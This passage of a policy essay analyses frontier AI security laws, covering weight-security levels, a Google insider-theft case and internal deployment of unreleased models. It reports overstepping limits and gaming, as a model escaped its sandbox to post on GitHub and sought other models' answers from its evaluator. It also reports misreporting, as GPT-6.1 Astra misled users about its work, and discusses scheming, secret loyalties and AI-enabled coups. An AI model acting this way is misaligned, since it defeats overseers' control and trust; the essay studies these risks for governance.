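| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
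| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Copy-resistant software for using weights, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage, four independent layers of security |
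| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and infrastructure built over decades | Storage on a network with no outside connection, eight independent layers of security |

Each security level includes the defenses of the levels below it. An organization cannot make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another, because an attacker needs only one route. If engineers have left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, the guards and hardware around the main copy do little to prevent theft.

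The lists are less certain for the higher security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 defenses would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that a company must cut the number of people authorized to access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

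In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers of security standards have since begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of these requirements for AI data centers.

For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel scale based on compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. The third adds formal compartments and labels on documents, and the fourth adds cryptographic separation and strict travel policies. At the fifth, the company bans remote work on the secrets and may need to house researchers on site. A company could reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its secrets.

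### Where the leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most direct recent estimate, putting the security of frontier companies at broadly SL3. That level would probably stop criminal groups but not a determined state. The essay doesn't explain the basis for this estimate, so it is best treated as an informed judgment. The essay also notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures closer to SL4. One allows only approved programs to run. Another limits outgoing traffic, but Anthropic enforces the limit through its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

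Anthropic's own claims are consistent with that estimate. In its report on AI Safety Level 3, a level on the company's safety scale, Anthropic describes its security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. The measures include two-person approval for certain actions and controls on the software that staff can run.

There is less evidence about algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest only that most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures in place. A company could protect its weights at SL3 while its researchers discuss unpublished methods in a chat channel open to all staff.

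Published safety policies record what companies have promised and are a weak guide to what they do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, found security measures for weights in 11 of 12 companies' policies, the exception being Naver's. Brundage and his co-authors (2026) conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Any ranking of companies by RAND level is therefore tentative.

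### Breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, the kind of place where researchers discuss their work, and obtained private information about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the incident but doesn't mention any theft of weights. If that account is right, the hacker took the kind of information that traffic limits protect least well.

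The essay considers several incidents at Anthropic in 2026 more worrying. In April, unauthorized users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. This happened on the day the company launched Project Glasswing, which offered the model to a limited set of users. In March, a misconfigured content system had revealed information about the model early, and Anthropic had mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code.

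In the Mythos case, the group reportedly used the model without Anthropic's approval through the contractor's access. This was less serious than copying the weights because Anthropic could still cut off access. But a security rule that covered only copying weights would not have addressed it.

Publicly known cases probably understate the risk. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. RAND also lists Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

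### What SB 53 covers

SB 53's clause on "unreleased model weights" holds a large frontier developer to its own security plan, but the text AGORA provides does not define "unreleased". If it means not yet on sale, the clause stops protecting a model's weights on the day the product launches. That would be odd, since the weights may then be on many more servers and remain just as dangerous to lose. The word could instead mean that the company has not published the weights, in which case the clause also covers the closed weights behind a commercial product and excludes only those that anyone can download.

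The second reading fits the clause's purpose better. It also fits the wording, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, and legislators did not use that term here. However, the Act's transparency report must give a model's "release date", which supports the narrower reading. A careful company would cover all its closed weights, and the legislature could settle the question with a short amendment.

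Other limits of the clause are clearer:

- It covers only frontier models, because the Act defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model". A small model with dangerous skills falls outside it, and so, on a literal reading, does a half-trained model that has not yet passed 10^26 operations.
- It covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue needs no security plan.
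- It refers to modification and transfer, but not to unauthorized use. If outsiders reach a model through a contractor's account, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview, they neither change nor copy its weights.
- It does not mention algorithmic secrets.
- It does not mention data centers. A serious plan for protecting weights would include the servers that hold them, but the clause does not require a company to prepare for an attack meant only to destroy equipment or interrupt training.

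A company can also meet the duty with a vague promise. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires "appropriate security controls" for models under development that reach its High capability threshold. If the company had promised protection at SL3, an official could compare its practices with RAND's list. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards, so a recognized security standard would put some pressure on them, but they would not have to adopt it.

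### The other laws

The New York and Illinois Acts go about as far on security as SB 53. New York requires detail, which makes a vague security plan harder to defend, and the Illinois audits could reveal that a company has not followed its plan. Neither state sets a minimum level of security.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It clearly covers closed weights after the product is on sale, and it is the only enacted clause in the five laws that mentions infrastructure. The meaning of "adequate" is debatable, but a regulator can argue that a company's protection is inadequate, which California's Attorney General cannot do.

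The duty falls on providers, so it is doubtful how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for itself. Article 55 also does not mention algorithmic secrets. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists algorithms, weights, servers and data sets among the things a provider could secure to protect a model. But a recital imposes no duty of its own, and this one concerns protecting the model, not the competitive or strategic value of a training method.

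California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than any of the American Acts. It would have required developers, before training a model, to put in place administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. That language would have covered unauthorized use through a contractor and weights at every stage of training.

Timing also matters because a developer cannot recover a model copy stolen in the first weeks of a training run by improving its security later, and because some of RAND's higher-level measures affect how a company builds its data centers, which can take years. But SB 1047's security duty covered models, so it would not have applied to a training method that the company had not yet used. The same is true of the laws that followed.

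| Law | Weights before release | Closed weights after release | Algorithmic secrets | Infrastructure | Regular outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Company's own plan | Company's own plan, or silent on the narrow reading | Silent | Only as part of the plan for weights | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Company's own plan, in detail | As SB 53 | Silent | As SB 53 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company's own plan | As SB 53 | Silent | As SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 |
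| EU AI Act | Doubtful before the model is on the EU market | Standard set by law | Preamble only | Standard set by law | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Standard set by law, from before training | Standard set by law | Silent | As part of protecting the model | Yearly |

Legislators probably left out algorithmic secrets partly because the laws concern catastrophic harm from models, and a stolen method leads to such harm less directly and less certainly than a stolen model does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should keep secret, and note that sharing some of them widely would be beneficial.

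### The case against fixed security standards

The most obvious objection to a legal minimum is that strict security slows research, because engineers wait for approvals, work on restricted machines and cannot talk freely with colleagues. These burdens are small at the lower security levels and severe at the fourth and fifth. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were expensive, but disagreed about whether the added protection was worth the disruption in particular organizations.

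A law could limit the cost by tying the required security level to what a company's models can do. If leading developers are already near SL3, requiring it would cost them little, but it would also add little beyond preventing backsliding. Requiring protection against states would be much more demanding, and because experts disagree about which measures would provide it, legislators have good reason not to write a detailed list into a statute.

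Critics also worry about competition. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models it discusses, because criminals might steal weights and spread them widely. It argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful companies would press ahead. This concern supports a rule that applies to all competitors. Such a rule would still not cover developers beyond the law's reach, and small firms would find it harder to afford, as Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*.

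Fixed rules can also fall behind attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If a 2022 statute had given companies 30 days to repair a serious flaw, that deadline might have seemed strict then but would be dangerously long now. RAND warns that a prescriptive framework can distract a security team from its organization's real needs, but also that a very flexible one can leave a company insecure even though it has followed every instruction.

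Legislators could avoid much of this problem by specifying the kind of attacker to defend against and leaving the security methods to a standards body that can revise them. A statute might require protection against criminal groups with a million dollars to spend. This description could also become outdated. RAND's classes assume that a better attack needs more people and money, but capable AI models may let one person do work that once took ten.

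Another objection is that publishing security plans helps attackers, for example by revealing which servers hold the weights or which alarms protect them. SB 53 addresses this by letting a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The public may learn very little from what remains, so oversight depends on someone trustworthy being able to read the full text, as the Illinois auditor will.

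### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. They found that regimes work less well when they lack a capable lead institution, clear requirements, checks on compliance or means of enforcement. SB 53 has penalties, but it has no common security requirements and no regular security checks.

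Mitch and colleagues set out four approaches to AI security. Under the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce to set security standards for developers of high-risk models, with protection against nation-states as one goal. Officials would inspect companies and try to break into their systems, and could suspend the operations of those that failed. They rate this approach high on security and compliance, but expect it to place the heaviest burden on industry.

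The federal government could instead buy AI only from developers it had authorized, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Outside assessors would check the companies periodically. This approach would cost industry less, but a company that didn't want government business could ignore it, and very strict requirements might discourage companies from selling to the government.

Under the third approach, an industry consortium would certify its members after outside audits. Companies might take the rules more seriously because they helped write them, but they would also have a reason to keep them lenient. The fourth approach relies on self-regulation, with government help such as shared intelligence, staff vetting and expert testing. Mitch and colleagues rate it low on both security and compliance, although it imposes no new burden.

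These approaches also differ in which companies they would reach. If a developer wanted to sell to the government, federal purchasing rules could apply to its whole security program, however much compute its models used. The mandatory regime would cover far more of the industry, but it would begin with companies registering their models and officials sorting those models into risk tiers. A laboratory with a valuable training method but no high-risk model might never have to register.

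## Insider threats

An insider is a person with legitimate access to a company's systems, premises or secrets who misuses that access. The person could be an engineer, a contractor or the chief executive. Developers can reduce this risk but not remove it, because they cannot train or run a model without giving some people access to it.

Some insiders steal model weights or secrets and take them to a competitor or a foreign government. Others sabotage the company's work, for example by disabling the software that monitors a model or corrupting its training data. A small group might also covertly use a model, or alter it to obey them, to gain power. These harms call for different defenses. Limiting outgoing data can slow a thief, but a saboteur doesn't need to send any data out. Requiring a colleague to review every code change may stop a saboteur, but it won't stop a manager who uses an unaltered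 model for private ends.

An outsider who has stolen an employee's password can look much like an insider, because both log in through a valid account. Requiring a physical login key would stop many such outsiders, but not insiders, who have their own keys. Whistleblowers may also disclose information without permission, but they do so to expose a danger or wrongdoing, as when a researcher sends a regulator one hidden test result. A researcher who sells the training code to a rival is a thief. Someone who publishes the whole code to prove that one test failed is harder to classify.

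### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented case of insider theft at a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The original indictment, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), states that his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about Google's AI data centers. He began uploading such information to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

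Ding took documents about Google's AI hardware and software, not a model. The four original charges concerned designs for two versions of Google's own AI chip, specifications for its systems of graphics chips, and the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. A later indictment expanded these to seven categories, including a network card that Google had designed for its AI supercomputers. A thief could not use these documents to run a Google model, but might use them to build a better machine for training models. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. The verdict concerned a smaller part of this material, more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic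 Espionage*.

He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A Google security employee testified that this removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the monitoring software used to spot suspicious files, according to The Wire China, which covered the trial. The search was also harder because Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it had marked only one in 100,000 as suspicious, analysts would have had 60 cases to examine every day.

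Google noticed a further batch of uploads in early December 2023. When an investigator called him, Ding said he wasn't planning to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding had taken the call in China, while an intern was scanning his badge at Google's office to make it look as if he was there. The indictment describes a system that should have alerted Google when an employee's login and badge were in different places, but according to The Wire China, the company failed to flag the mismatch.

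In late December, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his records and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The case is strong evidence that one engineer can slowly copy secrets from a rich and experienced company without being caught, but weaker evidence of how much harm such copying does. Prosecutors did not show that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and an expert witness for the defense thought it very implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. Ding's lawyers said he had taken notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors pointed to his pitch to investors, in which he offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

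### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, all the counts he faced. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the theft counts. The government's best evidence that Ding meant to work with state-controlled organizations was insufficient because it came from the autumn of 2023, several months after the uploads underlying the theft charges.

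Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for a "systematic" and "brazen" theft. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the espionage convictions back, and Ding is challenging his theft conviction.

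### Insiders who want power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group of insiders, perhaps the leaders of an AI company or a government, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

Their argument starts from the observation that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check if they obeyed the people seizing power. Leaders might openly build systems that answer only to them. An insider might also train a "secret loyalty" into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves the insider when it matters. If the company then used that model to help build later ones, they could inherit the loyalty and carry it into the armed forces and agencies that adopted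 them. The danger would be greatest if a few people had sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's, which could happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research at one company.

One objection is that a coup would require AI that can replace soldiers and administrators as well as programmers. Coups depend on physical force, and a company without weapons would have to gain control of someone else's. That makes a coup less likely in the near term, though it becomes easier as armed forces rely more on AI. A second objection is that competitors and governments could resist with strong models of their own. This is reassuring while several developers have similarly capable models, but less so if one pulls far ahead.

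A secret loyalty would also be difficult to hide. The conspirators would have to alter training data or code that colleagues can inspect, and testers might discover the result. But a loyalty triggered only by a rare phrase could survive many ordinary tests, and the conspirators might decide what the testers can see. Government oversight would only partly address this risk, since a head of state might be the person seeking power.

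No known case resembles the full scenario, so the concern about it rests on argument, unlike the concern about theft, which is supported by criminal convictions. But some of the precautions are useful even if the scenario is far-fetched. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training, and preventing anyone, including the chief executive, from deleting the records, also helps protect the company against ordinary sabotage.

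Senior people sometimes abuse their access. A court sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, to 18 months for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car program. The judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, according to the Department of Justice. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that Peter Williams, a former executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft. A security program that monitors only junior staff would miss people like them, though neither man was trying to seize power and neither company was acting as an AI developer in the relevant work.

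### What the AI laws require

SB 53 includes a clause on securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." The clause covers an engineer who copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model or trains a hidden loyalty into it. It would not have covered Ding's documents, which contained no weights. It also doesn't cover an employee who disables a monitoring system without touching the model, although the company's framework must separately address catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

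The text AGORA provides does not mention background checks, limits on how many people may have access, or removing access when somebody resigns. Such measures bind a company only if it commits to them in its own framework, and the same is true in New York and Illinois.

The word "unauthorized" is especially hard to apply to senior executives. Suppose an engineer alters a model so that it secretly favors the chief executive's interests. If the engineer acted alone, the change was plainly unauthorized. But if the chief executive ordered it, the company's lawyers could argue that the person with the highest authority had approved it. A framework could prevent this argument by stating that no individual can authorize such a change, but SB 53 doesn't require frameworks to say this.

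The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also fits a seizure of power poorly. A model that follows its owner's orders may be neither acting without human oversight nor evading control, and a bloodless takeover might not cause deaths or damage on the scale the definition requires. The definition fits a rogue employee's plot better, since a model that secretly obeyed the employee could be evading the developer's control.

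The security duty in the vetoed SB 1047 extended to misuse of a model, so it more plausibly covered insiders who use one covertly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, which a regulator could reasonably interpret to include protection against insiders, but the article does not mention vetting. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, includes background checks among its security measures.

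### Trade-secret and criminal law

Ordinary law already covers much of what the AI laws omit. Federal trade-secret law applies to any company, whatever its models or revenue, and protects chip designs and training methods as well as weights. Theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15. The law also gives companies some reason to guard their information, because it counts as a trade secret only if they have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Prosecutors therefore listed Google's guards, badges, login rules and staff training in the indictment.

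But these laws mainly protect the owner's property. The theft statute in Ding's case requires that the defendant intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically and know that the theft would injure the owner. It is poorly suited to sabotage, although computer-crime law may apply. It is also of little use against leaders who misuse their own company's model, because the company is the owner.

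Prosecution also usually comes late, and a competitor that has learned a training method still knows it after the thief is imprisoned. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and Google found them seven months after he stopped. If the FBI had needed two more days, he might have been out of its reach. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the government dropped the charges in another case, against the Chinese state-owned company Pangang, after 15 years.

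Criminal law can still deter theft. Chhabria refused Ding's request for home confinement partly because it would not discourage others. The government has also begun to sanction beneficiaries abroad, where lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short, as Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes. Sanctions don't return the secret either, but they punish people who may have gained from its theft. In October 2026 the government sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that one of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

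### The costs of stricter vetting

A legal duty to vet staff would act earlier, but it could easily lead to discrimination. Managers who read about Ding may treat Chinese nationality as a warning sign. American prosecutors made a similar mistake under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that the Biden administration ended in 2022. They brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. A judge acquitted one of them, Professor Anming Hu, on every charge, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records.

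Even a fair test would wrongly flag many people, because few employees are thieves. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom would steal its secrets, and a screening program that catches four of the five but also flags 2 percent of everybody else. The program would flag about 100 innocent people along with the four thieves. That may be tolerable if the company only checks their file transfers more closely, but if it dismisses everyone flagged, it loses about 25 honest employees for each thief it catches.

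Strict vetting would also drive away recruits. Frontier developers hire from all over the world, and a researcher who faces months of checks and questions about family abroad may prefer a competitor or a university. A rule that applied to every developer in the country would remove part of this disadvantage, but developers in other countries would still have an advantage in hiring.

Surveillance can silence internal critics too. A program that searches messages for signs of discontent will find people who think the company is careless about safety, and managers may be tempted to call them security risks. Employees who know this will keep their doubts to themselves. A company can reduce the problem by monitoring access to weights and secrets rather than opinions, and by keeping safety complaints away from the team that investigates leaks.

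Vetting also probably would not have stopped Ding. He had worked for two established chip-design companies before Google hired him, and he began taking files three years after he was hired. A block on uploads to personal accounts, or an alert when his badge and laptop were on different continents, would probably have been more effective. This suggests that a law should focus on access and monitoring, and reserve intrusive background checks for the few people who can copy or alter the most dangerous models.

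### Confidential indicators for regulators

A regulator could also ask for evidence about how well a company controls its insiders. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that this use is safe and include indicators, some about insider threats. The insider indicators are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators, and the public would get a summary of the rest.

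Useful indicators might include how many people can copy the weights, how many can change a model without a second approval, and how long the security team takes to examine an alert. Confidentiality matters because a thief who learned that a company's alerts waited three weeks for review would know how long he had before anyone investigated.

SB 53's internal-use summaries are already a suitable channel for reporting insider threats. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. However, the Act does not list any indicators that a summary must contain, and a company could reasonably treat the theft of weights as a security matter outside "internal use". The legislature could resolve this by naming insider threats in the clause on these summaries.

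A low number of detected incidents may mean only that detection is poor. In the summer of 2023, for example, Google could have truthfully reported that it knew of no theft by Ding. Regulators would learn more from a trial in which a trusted employee tries to copy dummy files and the company reports how long it took to notice. Indicators are least reliable when the insiders are the company's leaders, because they can decide what goes into the report. A regulator would then need access to the original records or to staff willing to talk.

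## Internal use of unreleased systems

Developers usually use a new model internally before anyone else can use it. Engineers have it write code and run experiments while evaluators are still testing it, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. While a model is used only internally, customers cannot report faults, independent researchers cannot test it, and officials may not know it exists.

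Developers also use released models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards or wider permissions than any customer gets. For this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) defines internally deployed models by the work they do, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The definition includes models that outsiders can also use. The legal difficulties are greatest for models that outsiders cannot use, because many duties fall due at release.

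### How harm could begin inside a company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe the main pathways in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They start with the access a model may have. A coding assistant that a bank buys can read the bank's files and suggest changes to them. At the developer, the same assistant might read and edit the code that trains its successor, start jobs on the company's computing cluster and hold the passwords those jobs need. Staff may also use a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals. The company also has less reason to improve a tool that only its employees see, because it won't lose customers if the tool is unreliable.

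A flaw in one model could pass to the next. If a model has learned to make tests pass even when the code doesn't work, and the company asks it to write the tests for its successor, the successor could pick up the same habit without anyone intending it. The successor could still score well because the tests would not detect the habit. Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which a model appears to behave well while covertly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming model used in AI research could weaken the software that monitors it, distort safety research or acquire computing power, and each success would make it harder to catch.

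Another problem is speed, because models that do AI research could help build better research models, which would then work faster still. Outsiders have so far been able to follow progress from public releases, but a company whose best model speeds up its own research may prefer not to sell that model to competitors. Capabilities could then advance much faster than the public record suggested, leaving governments little time to prepare. A small group with sole access to such systems would also be better able to seize power, as in the coup scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

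Human oversight may not keep up either. If a company's agents submit 2,000 code changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the company needs more than 60 engineers reviewing full time. Managers will be tempted to give most of that work to another model.

Much of this was conjecture when the Apollo report appeared in April 2025. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence about the permissions internal models had, and researchers had observed scheming only in controlled experiments, where it was incompetent. Internal use may also be safer than release, because the users are mostly experts, the developer can record everything the model does, and switching off an internal tool is easier than withdrawing a product from millions of customers. A model that sabotages research also hurts the company, so managers have a reason to look for sabotage. That reason is weaker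 if the damage falls on outsiders, or if looking properly would delay the next model.

### How much of the work models now do

These risks grow as models do more of a developer's work, and companies report that this share has risen quickly. Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to press reports that Stix and colleagues cite. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The forecast was early but fairly close for his own company. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

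Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has a comparable figure, so the increase is more credible than the exact numbers.

The share of code that models write is also only a rough guide to risk. A thousand lines of routine tests add more to the total than ten changed lines in the software that computes rewards for training the next model, though the ten lines matter more. A company whose models write 80 percent of its code, with an engineer checking every change, may be safer than one whose models write 30 percent without review. Charnock and colleagues suggest more informative measures, including the proportion of changes to the training software that a human expert reviews and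 how long models usually run without human steering.

### The long-horizon model that left its sandbox

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model it had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. According to *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* in The Indian Express, this was the general-purpose model that OpenAI said had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old mathematical problem. A limited group was using it under monitoring.

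In one task, researchers had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent over an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from outside services, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it tried to obtain other models' private solutions from the system evaluating it. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI said that earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met such a barrier.

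OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing evaluations had missed these failures. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the entire session and can stop it. It then restored limited access.

The case supports a cautious version of the argument about internal use. An unreleased model got past a technical barrier and acted outside the company, which in 2025 was mostly a hypothetical concern. However, the harm was slight, and these accounts show no sign of a hidden long-term goal; the model was too persistent in completing its task. OpenAI can also fairly claim that limited, monitored use let it find the problem before any customer did. But the model searched for a way out for more than an hour without anyone stopping it,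 and the monitor designed to catch such behavior came afterwards. The public account also comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), drawing on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, attributes the delay to tests in which the model too readily misled users about what it had done and went beyond the scope of its tasks without asking. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to finish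 difficult work.

OpenAI will reportedly keep the base model and train it further, so the decision protects customers from this version but doesn't settle what the company may do with the model. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but she spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use might be reasonable if the company isolates the model and gives it little access, but would be hard to justify if the model could edit training code, since a habit of misleading users about its work is at least as dangerous in that work. The Journal also reported that many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never planned to release.

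### Duties in California without a release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report only when they release a model, so they can give an unreleased model to their entire staff without publishing one. But Anthropic's offer of Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners would ordinarily count as deployment and require a report, unless the partners' main purpose was to help evaluate or develop the model.

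A developer that shelves a release therefore doesn't have to make the Act's main public disclosure about the model. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October and the model exceeded the compute threshold, the company would have had to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Because OpenAI decided the model was not good enough to launch, it doesn't have to publish those summaries, although its staff may keep using the model. The public learned about the problem from OpenAI's statements and from journalists.

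A large developer must still follow its framework, including what it says there about internal use. The Act's clause on reviewing safeguards applies when a company decides to use a model "extensively internally", but AGORA's text of the Act does not define "extensively". OpenAI called its use of the long-horizon model limited, so that use might have fallen outside the review clause but still under the general clause on internal use. A company could define the word in its framework by the number of users or hours of computing. The definition should ideally consider permissions too, because one copy with the right passwords can do more damage than many copies that only draft emails.

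The regular summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that hasn't assessed anything has nothing to summarize. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, but it largely decides how often to do so. With summaries due every three months, a model could also be used internally for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, before the state received anything about it.

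State officials have few instructions for handling these summaries. The Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers and publish a yearly report on them with the details removed. It also lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. None of these clauses mentions the internal-use summaries. An official who read an alarming summary would have no explicit authority under the Act to stop the company from using the model.

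The ban on misleading statements and the duty to report critical safety incidents also apply whether or not a model is on sale. The state's reporting system must record whether an incident was associated with internal use.

If the long-horizon model was above the compute threshold, these rules applied to OpenAI in July. The company had to follow its framework and summarize any relevant assessment for the state by the next date on its schedule. The Act did not require it to pause access, tell the public or ask permission before restoring it. The posting on GitHub would very likely not have breached SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky use, but that ban would have given the Attorney General a basis for questioning a more dangerous use.

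The rules also apply to any model OpenAI trains from the shelved base model, because a successor to a model over the threshold will be over it too.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act repeats California's clauses on internal use almost word for word, including the summaries every three months, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Because the Act also demands detail, a company that writes only that it "monitors internal systems appropriately" in its framework may pass in California, but New York's officials could ask which systems it monitors, what the monitoring covers and who responds to an alert.

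The Illinois Act takes the same approach, and its yearly audits will add an outside check from 2028. If a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve any internal model before more than 100 employees can use it, the auditor could ask for the committee's records and compare them with the dates on which staff gained access. However, the audit may take place months after the company has retired the model. If the framework contains no promise about internal approval, the auditor may have little to examine.

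### When a model reaches the European market

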